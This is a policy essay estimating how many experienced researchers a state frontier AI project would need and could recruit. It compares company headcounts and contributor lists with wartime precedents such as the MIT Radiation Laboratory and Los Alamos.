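# Moving Commercial AI Researchers into a State Frontier Project

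## Why the supply of researchers matters to a crash programme

A state frontier project is a programme in which a government directs the training of one of the world's most capable AI models, either in its own laboratory or in a company it has taken over. Private companies do most of this work today. People who propose or fear a state project usually imagine a crash programme, in which a government accepts very high costs to save time. They compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb during the Second World War. A crash programme in AI would need specialised chips, a great deal of electricity, and people who know how to train large models. Nearly all of those people work for private companies. If they are few, or are slow or unwilling to move, a lack of staff might determine when the project could begin, however much hardware the government had.

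### What frontier training involves

Frontier training means training an AI model to a capability at or near the highest anyone has reached, using tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the model predicts text well and, later, carries out tasks well.

Engineers begin by collecting text and computer code from the web, books and licensed archives. They add material written by other AI models, remove duplicates and rubbish, and decide how much of each kind to train the model on. Meanwhile, programmers prepare the software for the cluster, the thousands of chips that will train the model together. A frontier model does not fit on one chip, so the software has to split the model and the data across the chips and keep them exchanging results. Some part of a cluster this large is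 always failing, so the software also has to detect faults, work around them and resume from a saved copy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, lists the software that handles faulty chips among the things a saboteur could attack.

Researchers also run small experiments to guess how a design will perform at a far larger size. They train many small models with different designs, measure how performance grows with computation, and extend the curve. These curves are called scaling laws, and according to Hendrycks and colleagues they have held across fifteen orders of magnitude of computation. But a trick that helps a small model sometimes does nothing for a large one, or makes its training unstable. Experienced staff are valuable partly because they can guess which tricks will work at scale.

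The cluster then trains a single model for weeks or months. A small group watches the measurements around the clock. If the model's error suddenly jumps, the group has to decide whether to wait, go back to a saved copy or change a setting. A wrong decision can waste weeks of expensive machine time.

The model that comes out of the long training run can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Researchers address this with further training, called post-training. They show the model worked examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. They also test what the model can do, including how people could misuse it.

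Hendrycks and colleagues point out that leading companies spend the vast majority of their money on computation rather than on researchers or data. This shows which input is most expensive, but it is weaker evidence about which is scarce, because a shortage of researchers can delay a project even when they account for a small share of its budget.

### Breakout time, and why a rival would want to know it

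Breakout time is the time between a state's decision to start a frontier project and when the project yields a decisive capability. (Arms-control specialists use the same term for the time a country would need to make enough fissile material for one bomb.) Start-up time is the first part, from the decision to the start of the first serious frontier training run. It includes recruiting, vetting and moving staff, and finding them a computing cluster. The long training run, post-training and any research that follows make up the rest.

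Rivals' interest in these numbers is clearest in the deterrence theory of AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, may lose control of it and endanger everyone. If the state keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. Rivals have a reason to stop the project before it finishes in either case, and the three men think stopping it would be fairly easy.

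"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of measures that states could take against a rival's bid for AI dominance. It starts with spying and rises to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model disappoints, and then to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes on data centres are near the top, followed by wider hostilities. The paper argues that burying a data centre would not help much, because construction would take three to five times as long and saboteurs could strike in the meantime. A state that knew this would hesitate to bid for dominance. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

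Under such a regime, states would tolerate commercial AI and threaten only the projects that seek dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to tell the two apart through both inspections and espionage, and the espionage could include tracking what a company's scientists are working on. But a company serving ordinary customers already has much of what a state project needs, namely the chips, the code and the staff, so a rival has to judge how fast the company could become a state project.

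Suppose, as an illustration, that a rival needs four months to notice a project, judge its purpose and prepare a response. If breakout takes two years, the rival can wait for good evidence. If it takes three months, waiting for good evidence means acting too late, so the rival has a motive to move against a commercial laboratory on suspicion alone.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but doubts that it could do more than slow AI progress for a while, and warns that it invites military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and that would be dangerously unstable. These objections to relying on deterrence seem serious, but they don't make breakout time less important, because the more violent the available response, the worse it is to misjudge how soon a rival could be ready.

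### How the idea of a state project spread

The proposal reached a wide audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In one of them, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location while Congress paid for an enormous computing cluster. He did not think this required literal nationalisation. The relationship might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing, with a joint venture of laboratories, cloud companies and government. He expected extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, and presented all this mainly as a forecast. He said little about how the arrangements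 would come about, calling it "a story for another day".

In its November 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first, as the trade outlet MeriTalk reported, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people in every intellectual domain. The wording suggests a secret town in the desert, and Hendrycks and colleagues understood it that way. They objected that satellites would easily spot such a compound, that China would not wait for it to succeed, and that a large fraction of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. But Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had more or less left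 the matter to the executive branch. A project run through contracts might not require any researchers to move.

More detailed planning followed. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) drew on twelve months' work on how to set up and secure a national project, and warned that doing so would not be easy. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asked how to make a government-centralised project less dangerous, without taking a side on whether the government should centralise the work.

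By 2026 the debate had turned to public ownership of AI. In March, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said it might be better if AGI were a government project, though according to Futurism he added that this did not seem very likely on the current path. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) reports that Italy's Five Star Movement adopted a call for "state-run" AI.

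In August, the security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders published *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the case for nationalisation that discusses staff the most. They consider the possibility that the two companies never become profitable. If investors abandon the companies, they want the government to take them over and turn their research side into national laboratories under democratic control, with local or regional bodies running the computers like a water or power utility. The public would get open models accountable to it rather than to shareholders. Researchers would get civil-service pay, and those who disliked that could go elsewhere. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Spencer Ackerman (2026) makes the harsher proposal of seizing the companies without rescuing their owners.

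In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, which is outright government ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that competing firms find out what works through the market. If the government part-owned the industry, he says, officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and innovation would stagnate. Where AI causes problems, he prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

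Neither side is really arguing about speed. Schneier and Sanders would even like to limit training resources, which is close to the opposite of a crash programme. But their remark about pay points to a problem for any state project, because the staff the government most needs have the best offers elsewhere. Outright seizure may also be the less likely path. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks that state control is already coming through equity stakes, procurement and national-security vetoes. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, complains that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

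### Taking over a laboratory or building one

These proposals use the same terms but would affect the people involved very differently. In a lab takeover, the state takes control of an existing company laboratory with its staff, code and computers in place. To staff a new laboratory, the state recruits people from several employers.

Schneier and Sanders describe a takeover, while the desert compound would be a new laboratory. Aschenbrenner's merger lies between the two, since whole teams would transfer but would have to relocate and combine several companies' ways of working. Kuiken's contracts are the mildest option and leave the company in charge of its own staff.

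A state project can start much sooner by taking over an existing company than by founding a new laboratory. After a takeover, the team that ran the last training run is already in place, and the main risk is that members resign or fail the security checks. A new laboratory has to persuade or compel each researcher to come, and those who come may have to leave their old employer's code behind and learn to work with strangers. A government might also make researchers more likely to join by restricting frontier work elsewhere. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that federal control over the supply of computing could amount to a ban on frontier training outside the official project, although the legal basis is contested. Researchers who wanted to stay at the frontier would then have only one place in the country to work.

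### When more people would help

Even a government that could hire every researcher it wanted might still not reach AGI sooner. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that whether an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project could shorten the path to AGI depends on the problem's "surface area", meaning how readily it splits into parts that different people can work on at the same time. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40 per cent of its national income on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because the basic science was missing and nobody could have said what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had broken the problem down into parts such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, so more money could speed up the work.

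Levin and Maas suggest several signs that a field is ready for a crash programme. Researchers can list the remaining sub-problems and see several ways round each likely obstacle. Experiments give results quickly. Progress depends more on equipment than on new ideas, because, as they put it, hiring twice as many top researchers does not cleanly produce twice as many theoretical advances. In 2020 they thought AI was probably not ready, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding. That reason no longer holds. By the summer of 2026, people were talking about trillion-dollar valuations for OpenAI and Anthropic. In this respect, at least, the field looks much readier for a crash programme than it did in 2020.

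Some steps of frontier training can probably absorb more staff than others. Cleaning data and running small experiments divide well among many people. The long training run doesn't, because there is only one model and decisions about it come in sequence, so many newcomers would mostly get in the way. A crash programme could therefore use extra staff for data and small experiments, but would depend on a few experienced people for the long run.

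The remaining disagreement is over whether researchers or chips are the binding constraint, the input whose shortage sets the pace however much of the others is available. One view is that researchers are, because few people have ever run frontier training and some of them would refuse or fail vetting. A government with plenty of chips would then have to wait until it had assembled a team that could use them. The other view is that chips are, because a government could gather enough researchers in weeks or months by taking over a laboratory or paying well. Those researchers would then have to wait for chips, buildings and power, which take longer to obtain.

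## How many people can run frontier training, and how many a project needs

Published estimates of how many people could help build a frontier model range from a couple of hundred to tens of millions. They differ so widely mainly because they cover different groups and were made for different purposes. A government would have to decide which group it needed before it could use any of these figures for planning.

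### Estimates of the pool

The widest range of estimates comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the number in the thousands for technical staff at frontier AI companies, and in the tens of millions for all software engineers plus everyone at AI chip companies. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. He calls the numbers rough and takes them from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict large training runs and ban dangerous research. Inspectors enforcing such a ban would have good reason to count generously, because they would have to consider anyone who might contribute to forbidden research,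 including talented people who have never used a large cluster. Most of the people counted this way could not staff a training run for a project in a hurry.

Naveen Rao, then head of generative AI at the data company Databricks, counted a much narrower group. In a Wall Street Journal article by Katherine Bindley, as reposted by OODA Loop, he thought there might be only a couple of hundred qualified people who had trained large language models from scratch or could help with hard problems such as hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence. The figure goes back at least to that article, which *The Fight for AI Talent* (Robert-Nicoud, 2024) dates to 27 March 2024. The Blaze's *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?* later applied it to the expertise needed to train cutting-edge models, which is a slightly different claim, because Rao also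 included people who could help with hallucinations but had never trained a model.

Rao was describing his experience as a recruiter, and the article doesn't explain how he arrived at the number. Companies have trained many more large models since March 2024, and each run has taught more people how to do it, so the number is probably higher now. I still expect it to be far below Scher's tens of thousands, because of how people acquire the skill.

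Researchers can develop good ideas with very little hardware. Scher cites work by Peter Barnett on the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Around half of them needed less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. A university group can afford that, so the people who might invent something useful are numerous and scattered. But researchers can only find out which ideas still work at full scale by testing them on a large cluster, so the people who have learned to judge this are those whose employers gave them access to one. The number of large runs therefore limits how many people have this experience, however many graduates universities produce.

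Employers can still widen the pool by training people new to the field. Contrary Research quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in November 2024 that the company had concentrated on "senior hires from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast". Physicists with no background in AI can evidently become useful, at least when they join an experienced team. A new laboratory with few experienced people would find it harder to train them.

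### Company staff, and how many of them do research

Company headcounts look like firmer evidence than a recruiter's impression, but they include a great many people who have never trained a model.

Anthropic's headcount is the best documented, because the company has filed to sell shares to the public. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports from the filing that Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, so at least 4,360 of the 5,300, or 82 per cent, had joined in the previous 21 months. The headcount is therefore a poor guide to how many people at Anthropic have seen several frontier runs from start to finish, although some of the recent hires had surely trained large models elsewhere.

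OpenAI's size is less certain. Palazzolo's *OpenAI* (2026), an organisation chart last updated in July, gives roughly 4,500 employees, while the jobs-data site TrueUp gives 7,000. Hiring during the year may explain part of the gap. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) reported in March that the company planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 by the end of the year, which implies that it already had somewhat more than 4,000. If hiring went to plan, 4,500 was out of date by July. Press counts of Anthropic had the same problem. The Information gave around 3,000 employees in May 2026, four months before the date of the company's own figure of 5,300.

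In September 2025, Epoch AI (2025), a research group that collects data on the industry, put OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff in the thousands but "still well behind" Google DeepMind's. The comparison is rough. Epoch AI's *AI companies* explains that OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may work outside the AI division, and that counting only an AI division can leave out AI researchers elsewhere in the company. Outsiders know less about Meta's laboratory, xAI and the Chinese companies. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* notes that a laboratory inside a larger company does not have to publish its own figures, and that DeepSeek operates in a country without strong public reporting requirements.

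Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the positions that the leading companies were advertising in early March 2026. Research made up 12 per cent of Anthropic's openings and 7 per cent of OpenAI's. Sales and related work made up 31 per cent at Anthropic and 28 per cent at OpenAI, up from 17 and 18 per cent a year earlier. Denain and Hutcheson warn that openings show whom a company wants to hire rather than its current staff, and that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none.

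As a crude estimate, if the existing staff had the same mix as the openings, Anthropic would have about 640 researchers and OpenAI, using the 4,500 figure, about 315. Those numbers are probably too low. Both companies did proportionately less selling when they were smaller, so their longer-serving staff should lean towards research, and many engineers who build training systems may not be counted under "research" at all. Excluding only the sales staff leaves about 6,900 people across the two companies, but that includes lawyers, recruiters and people who work on the apps. The two companies probably have between 1,000 and 6,900 technical staff who contribute to training, and I'd guess the number is in the lower half of that range.

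### Where experienced people work

People learn frontier training by working on large clusters, so most of those who can do it work for the few companies that have such clusters. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* describes data on computing use at five leading laboratories and a separate study of China's six leading AI firms, which together make at most eleven employers. Some people who have left these employers work at smaller companies and universities, but a government seeking recent experience at the largest scale would find it in a small number of offices, mostly in the United States and China. The main exception is Google DeepMind, headquartered in London.

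The American and Chinese pools are hard to compare. Chinese companies publish capable models, and more of their technical reports name contributors, but the companies have often trained on fewer chips. DeepSeek says that it trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips, well below the tens of thousands that define frontier training here. A team that has done this is very good at getting results from limited hardware, but it may not have dealt with the faults that appear when a cluster is ten or fifty times as large. More of the staff at American companies have that experience, although many of them are foreign-born.

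People move between the companies so often that a list of who works where quickly goes out of date. According to The Blaze, 11 of the 14 people who wrote the paper on LLaMA, the first of Meta's Llama models, had left Meta by 2025, and some of them founded the French company Mistral. A government considering a lab takeover would want to know who ran the training of the company's most recent model, because the team that trained its best-known one may have left.

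### How large a team has to be

Industry executives tend to give very small numbers. Sam Altman thinks companies are betting on a "medium-sized handful of people" to make the breakthroughs that lead to superintelligence (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wants "a very strong group of a dozen or a couple dozen people" (The Executive Brief, *Zuckerberg says breakthroughs need a dozen elite AI researchers, not hundreds*). The investor David Cahn has claimed that Meta and other laboratories cap their research teams at 50 people (TBPN Digest, 2025, *Sequoia's David Cahn*).

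These men are talking about who has the ideas and makes the decisions. Zuckerberg's couple of dozen people can be productive because thousands of others at Meta already run the data centres, maintain the software and buy the data. A state that hired only the couple of dozen, instead of taking over the whole company, would have to find the rest somewhere else.

Contributor lists in companies' technical reports give a fuller picture. The 2023 paper on the first LLaMA lists 14 authors. A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's report on a much larger model, listed more than 500 people. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3 lists about 200, of whom roughly 150 appear under research and engineering; the others annotated data or worked on business and compliance. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000.

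Companies have different rules about whom to credit, so although Gemini 2.5 lists twenty times as many people as DeepSeek-V3, the model did not need twenty times as many researchers. Meta credited only people who had worked on Llama 3 for at least a fifth of the project's duration, and named as core contributors only those who had worked on it for at least two-thirds. A company that credits anyone who helped will have a far longer list for the same amount of work. Long lists also include people who tested the model for misuse, prepared its release or adapted it for products. A crash programme could postpone much of the product work, but dropping the testing would be unwise.

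The same lists leave out essential people. Staff at a cloud company may have built the cluster, and other engineers may have written the training software years earlier for a previous model. Contractors who write or grade example answers rarely appear by name, and companies differ in how much of this work they keep in-house. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings at xAI for work on human data, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no dedicated openings for human labellers. DeepSeek's short list therefore shows that about 150 researchers and engineers were enough to design and train a strong model once they had a working cluster and several years of their own software. The list does not cover the full staff that a laboratory starting from nothing would need.

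The Information reported that OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, a month before it released GPT-4, then the most capable model in the world. That figure includes employees who had nothing to do with training, although Microsoft supplied the computers. Today's models go through much more reinforcement learning and run on much larger clusters, so training one would probably take more people now, unless AI systems do enough to make up for the added work.

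I think the most plausible size for a core team, the people the run could not go ahead without, is 100 to 300. Aschenbrenner's prediction of a few hundred researchers falls within or a little above that range. A project that also had to build its own software, collect its own data and develop several models at once might want 1,000 technical staff, but many of the extra people could learn on the job.

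### Which roles are hardest to fill

The number of researchers alone can hide a shortage of particular skills, since 300 people who only knew how to clean data could not train a model. OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report gives an unusually detailed breakdown of the work, crediting separate groups for pre-training (the long training run), reinforcement learning, evaluation and deployment. Within pre-training, it separately lists the people who scaled up the cluster, wrote the software that spreads training across it, prepared the data, checked the hardware and designed the model. It also lists people for "training run babysitting", many of whom appear under the other headings too. Their work on other parts of the system presumably helped them tell what had gone wrong during the run.

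Pre-training leads are probably the scarcest. They choose the design and decide what to do when something goes wrong during the long training run. Few organisations do such runs, and each does them only occasionally, so there are few chances to learn. Rao's account of Databricks supports this. The company had no trouble finding software engineers but was short of people who had trained models from scratch or could solve the hardest problems. The best of them could get a million dollars a year or more in early 2024. By June 2025, Cahn described signing bonuses of $100 million for top researchers.

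High pay doesn't prove that a job is hard to fill. A company spending tens of billions on computing will pay a great deal for someone who makes that computing slightly more productive, even if a cheaper person could do the job adequately. A government that wanted only speed could settle for the cheaper person. But if the extra productivity decides who is ahead, as the companies seem to believe, the government would need the same people they do.

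Distributed-systems engineers, who keep thousands of chips working on one model, come close behind. Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that top researchers need strong software engineering as well as statistics and linear algebra, must apply all of it on giant computer systems, and train for years to reach this level. Few engineers have all these skills, though large cloud companies employ many who have some of them. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, Meta's run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, mostly because of hardware, but needed significant manual intervention only three times. Software handled nearly all the recoveries, and a new laboratory would need engineers who could write similar software.

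The supply of people for reinforcement learning is harder to judge. Denain and Hutcheson found several openings at Anthropic for people to build the simulated tasks on which models practise, including one on a team for "ultra-realistic" long tasks. They also found a team at OpenAI working on methods in which models learn from simulators and from playing against themselves. The method has only recently been used at large scale in language models, so nobody has many years' experience of it. But the work of building practice tasks can be divided among many people, and much of it requires ordinary programming or knowledge of a subject. I suspect the people in short supply are the few who understand how such training goes wrong at scale.

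The remaining roles look easier to fill. Data work needs only a few experienced people to direct it. People outside the companies can learn much of the evaluation work, because testing a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. A government can hire contractors for hardware operations. Anthropic was recruiting engineers to oversee outside firms that design and build its data centres.

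Research roles make up only 7 or 12 per cent of advertised openings, which is slight evidence against the view that researchers are the main shortage. But companies recruit the best-known researchers by approaching them directly, and a very small number of vacancies can delay a whole project, so I would not put much weight on the percentages either way.

### A worked example for the United States

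Suppose the American frontier companies employ 20,000 people. The counts for OpenAI and Anthropic come to about 10,000, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI could plausibly account for the rest. Some of these employees work abroad, which this estimate ignores. If half are technical, the national pool is 10,000, the low end of Scher's figure of tens of thousands. If 15 per cent of that pool have worked for a substantial time on a large training run, there are 1,500 experienced people, or an average of 300 at each of the five companies. That seems reasonable compared with DeepSeek's 150 and the 500 or more names on Meta's list.

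The percentages below are the share of the country's experienced people that each size of core team would take, under these middle assumptions and under lower and higher ones. All the inputs are guesses.

| Case | Technical staff | Share with large-run experience | Experienced people | Team of 100 | Team of 300 | Team of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,000 | 10% | 500 | 20% | 60% | 200% |
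| Middle | 10,000 | 15% | 1,500 | 7% | 20% | 67% |
| High | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 25% |

A team of 100 experienced people is feasible in every case. A team of 300 is feasible in the middle case, but it would equal the entire experienced staff of one company. The government could get that team immediately by taking over one company, if nearly everyone stayed. If it recruited evenly from all five, it would have to persuade one in five experienced people at each to join, while their employers tried to keep them. A team of 1,000 would take all the experienced staff of more than three of the five companies in the middle case, and in the low case only half that many experienced people exist.

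Some experienced people will refuse or fail vetting. If half do, every percentage in the table doubles. In the middle case, the team of 300 would then need 40 per cent of those who remain, and the team of 1,000 would need more people than remain. The project could instead require experience of a large run from only a third of the 1,000-person team. It would then need about 333 such people, close to the number needed for the team of 300.

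The few people able to lead a training run should be counted separately. If Rao's estimate of a couple of hundred worldwide still holds, a project that needed 20 would need about a tenth of them, and some live in rival countries. If a handful of them refused to join, it could do more damage than if a hundred data engineers refused.

A similar rough estimate for China gives a smaller pool. If each of its six leading firms had a group the size of DeepSeek's, the country would have about 900 people who had trained strong models, and a core team of 300 would take a third of them. Fewer of them would have worked on a cluster of tens of thousands of chips. A Chinese project might therefore find enough capable people who would still have to learn to use the largest clusters.

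## How wartime governments assembled scientists

A core team of 100 to 300 people is small by the standards of the Second World War, when several governments gathered thousands of scientists. The fastest had a laboratory working within a month. Germany set up an office to reassign scientists, but more than a year passed before they returned from the front in large numbers. Speed depended far more on whether officials knew where the scientists were, whether the army had already taken them, and whether a building and equipment were ready than on how much force a government could use.

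### Contracts instead of orders

Before 1940 the American federal government paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. In June 1940, as France was falling, the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to create the National Defense Research Committee. A year later Roosevelt placed the committee inside a larger agency led by Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reconstructs how the agency found people and put them to work.

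The committee started with eight members and no laboratories. At its first meeting it decided to pay other organisations to do the research. That summer it asked universities to list their facilities, their staff and the work under way. The committee's staff came to call this list "the Bible". For each problem, officials looked for the institution that would need the fewest new people, machines and buildings. They cared far more about speed and quality than about cost or spreading the money fairly, and ten states received 90 per cent of it.

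A proposal could pass review within a week. Contractors then usually began under a letter of intent, a short promise to pay, weeks or months before anyone signed the full contract. Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, on the understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. Each contract stated a problem and a due date for the final report, and let the researchers choose the method.

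Bush also had to make it worthwhile for employers to lend their best people. On top of direct costs, OSRD paid overheads of 50 per cent to universities and 100 per cent to firms. The first contract let the government decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign it. After long negotiations, the companies got the first right to patent what they invented, and the government got a free licence for military use. The government kept its claim to patents from university laboratories where it supplied most of the equipment and staff.

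By October 1941, OSRD research had involved 78 per cent of America's top physicists and 52 per cent of its top chemists, as ranked in a standard directory. That was about sixteen months after the committee's founding and two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. OSRD never had more than about 1,500 staff. Most of the tens of thousands of scientists it engaged stayed on a university or company payroll, although many moved to another city.

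### Lists of names, and the draft

Governments also tried to keep track of scientists centrally. Britain had reason to because in the First World War it had let Henry Moseley, one of the best physicists of his generation, serve as a signals officer at Gallipoli, where he was killed. In 1939 the Ministry of Labour, with help from the Royal Society, the national academy of science, compiled a Central Register of people with scientific, technical and professional qualifications. A ministry that needed a specialist in radio valves could find names in the Register. A separate schedule of reserved occupations kept many skilled workers out of the armed forces.

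The Cambridge physicist John Cockcroft had already arranged for about eighty university physicists to spend time at Britain's secret coastal radar stations around the outbreak of war, so the radar programme did not have to wait for the Register. Most of the delay in recruiting the physicists therefore fell in peacetime.

The American equivalent was the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel. According to an organisation chart in *The National Roster* (2021), its purpose was to give the government facts about the people and equipment in colleges, universities and industry. The National Resources Planning Board planned it in 1940 as a punch-card index, according to a Swann Galleries auction catalogue. Its director, Leonard Carmichael, the president of Tufts College, sent out questionnaires.

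The country's main radar laboratory had been running for two months by the date of Roosevelt's letter. Its founders had telephoned people they knew to staff it, and Bush's committee likewise filled its positions largely from its members' acquaintances. The few dozen people a new laboratory needs first tend to know each other already. A card index is probably more useful later, when the laboratory needs hundreds of competent people its leaders have never met.

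The bigger danger was that the army would take the scientists first. On 16 September 1940, Congress created the Selective Service System to run the draft, according to a history of war production on ibiblio. Time's *Technical Deferment* reported a warning from the head of the University of Glasgow that a country can turn a chemist into a soldier fairly quickly but can't do the reverse. The American remedy was deferment, in which an employer asked the draft authorities to leave a particular man in his job.

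Draft deferments were applied unevenly. In August 1942 The Harvard Crimson's *Give Us the Blueprints* complained that the armed forces let each university decide whom to recommend. Some universities requested deferments for almost all their students, whatever the subject, while Harvard did not even request them for its technicians. Officials mainly improvised when labour shortages appeared in 1943 and 1944, using special deferments and emergency recruitment campaigns, according to a later chapter on ibiblio. An OSRD office spent much of its time on deferments for the agency's contractors. Even so, in spring 1944 the draft director for Massachusetts demanded fifty men from the radar laboratory. MIT's president, Karl Compton, protested that nine-tenths of his best colleagues' worrying was about the draft, and Bush intervened to keep the men. At least 15,000 American scientists served in the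 armed forces during the war.

The draft helped recruiters too. ETHW's *Oral-History:Louis F. Moose* describes a young Berkeley engineer who joined the radar laboratory in May 1941 because his professor recruited him. He also had a low draft number, which meant an early call-up, so he was probably choosing between the laboratory and the army, even though nobody ordered him to work on radar. Many recruits of his age were in the same position, so the American system was less voluntary than its contracts suggest.

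### A radar laboratory in 25 days

The Radiation Laboratory at MIT is the best evidence that a state can assemble experts almost at once. In September 1940 a British mission brought the cavity magnetron to Washington. The device produced short radio waves with enough power for a radar set that could fit in an aircraft. An American committee decided that exploiting it would take a central laboratory staffed by physicists. It first considered putting the laboratory at a military airfield in Washington, but turned to MIT after finding that it had no authority to run a laboratory itself.

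On 17 October 1940, MIT agreed to host the radar laboratory. At a lunch in Boston on 30 October, two organisers described the work to about two dozen recruits, each of whom had already signed a secrecy agreement. The laboratory held its first group meeting on 11 November and had about 30 physicists by mid-December. On 4 January 1941, 79 days after MIT agreed, a makeshift radar on an MIT roof picked up echoes from buildings across the river.

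Hardly anyone in America was a microwave radar engineer, and so none of the first recruits was. Most were nuclear physicists who understood high-frequency electronics from building particle accelerators. Ernest Lawrence, who had invented one of the main types of accelerator, knew nearly all of them and persuaded many to come. British physicists had already solved the hardest technical problem, MIT had spare rooms, and manufacturers could supply parts, so work could start almost as soon as the scientists arrived, which they did quickly.

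The American Institute of Physics describes the laboratory's growth from 30 physicists to almost 3,900 people by late 1945. Staff numbers peaked at 3,897 in August 1945, including 1,189 scientists and engineers. The rest were technicians, machinists, clerks and other support staff. In total, the laboratory employed 6,215 people during the war.

Pay caused friction even there. Physicists on leave from a university earned salaries based on their old ones, while people from industry earned more for similar work. By 1942 the gap had grown so wide that administrators worried about morale and introduced selective merit raises.

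### Los Alamos and its soldiers

The bomb laboratory took longer to set up, mainly because the army put it in an empty place. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer agreed in October 1942 that a central laboratory was needed, and in November they settled on the site of a boys' school on a mesa in New Mexico. According to the short history *Los Alamos*, the army awarded the construction contracts in December, with housing for about 300 people. The University of California became the operator on 1 January 1943, and by early spring borrowed machines and the first scientists were arriving. Many came in existing groups, beginning with people who had already worked on the problem with Oppenheimer in California, and some brought accelerators from their universities. They finished their first experiment in July.

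Los Alamos took about six months to go from the decision to a staffed laboratory, and nine to get a first result. The planners expected 300 people, but about 3,500 lived there by the end of 1943, about 5,700 a year later and 8,200 at the end of 1945, including families, guards and maintenance workers.

Groves originally wanted the scientists to join the army, but several leading physicists refused and worked as civilians. The Manhattan Project's managers expected the continuing draft to leave them short of technicians and junior scientists, so the army created the Special Engineer Detachment on 22 May 1943 (doc.surf, *Special Engineer Detachment*). The detachment posted soldiers with technical skills to the project. Sciencemadness' *Scientists in uniform* explains that many of these soldiers were scientists who had missed the first round of recruitment and then received a draft notice.

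The first soldiers of the Army's Special Engineer Detachment reached Los Alamos in October 1943. Nearly 475 were there by the end of the year, and 1,800 in August 1945. At one point 42 per cent of the laboratory's staff was in uniform. About 29 per cent of the detachment had college degrees, according to *Engineers behind the Manhattan Project* (Spivey, 2025). Many of the others were machinists, electricians or students whose courses the war had interrupted.

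The soldiers had little say in where they went. The Nuclear Museum follows one class of 30 mechanical engineers from an army training course at the University of Maryland. The army sent nine of them to the Manhattan Project's plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. It soon moved two to a laboratory at MIT, one to an office in New York and one to Los Alamos, and left the other five at Oak Ridge.

American compulsion thus worked best on junior staff. The army could order a young machinist to New Mexico on a soldier's pay, and he would be useful there because someone senior told him what to make. Oppenheimer had to persuade the senior people individually. The equivalent for a state frontier project would be to draft engineers for data and hardware work while negotiating with the people able to lead a training run.

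### What the bomb scientists were waiting for

Once Los Alamos had its scientists, they could not test a bomb until other people had made enough enriched uranium or plutonium. In 1943 there was not enough of either for even one bomb. The project's leaders expected enough within about two years, and *Los Alamos* describes the laboratory's job as designing the bomb before the material arrived. This worked for the uranium bomb, whose designers had essentially finished by early 1945 and then waited for Oak Ridge to enrich enough uranium.

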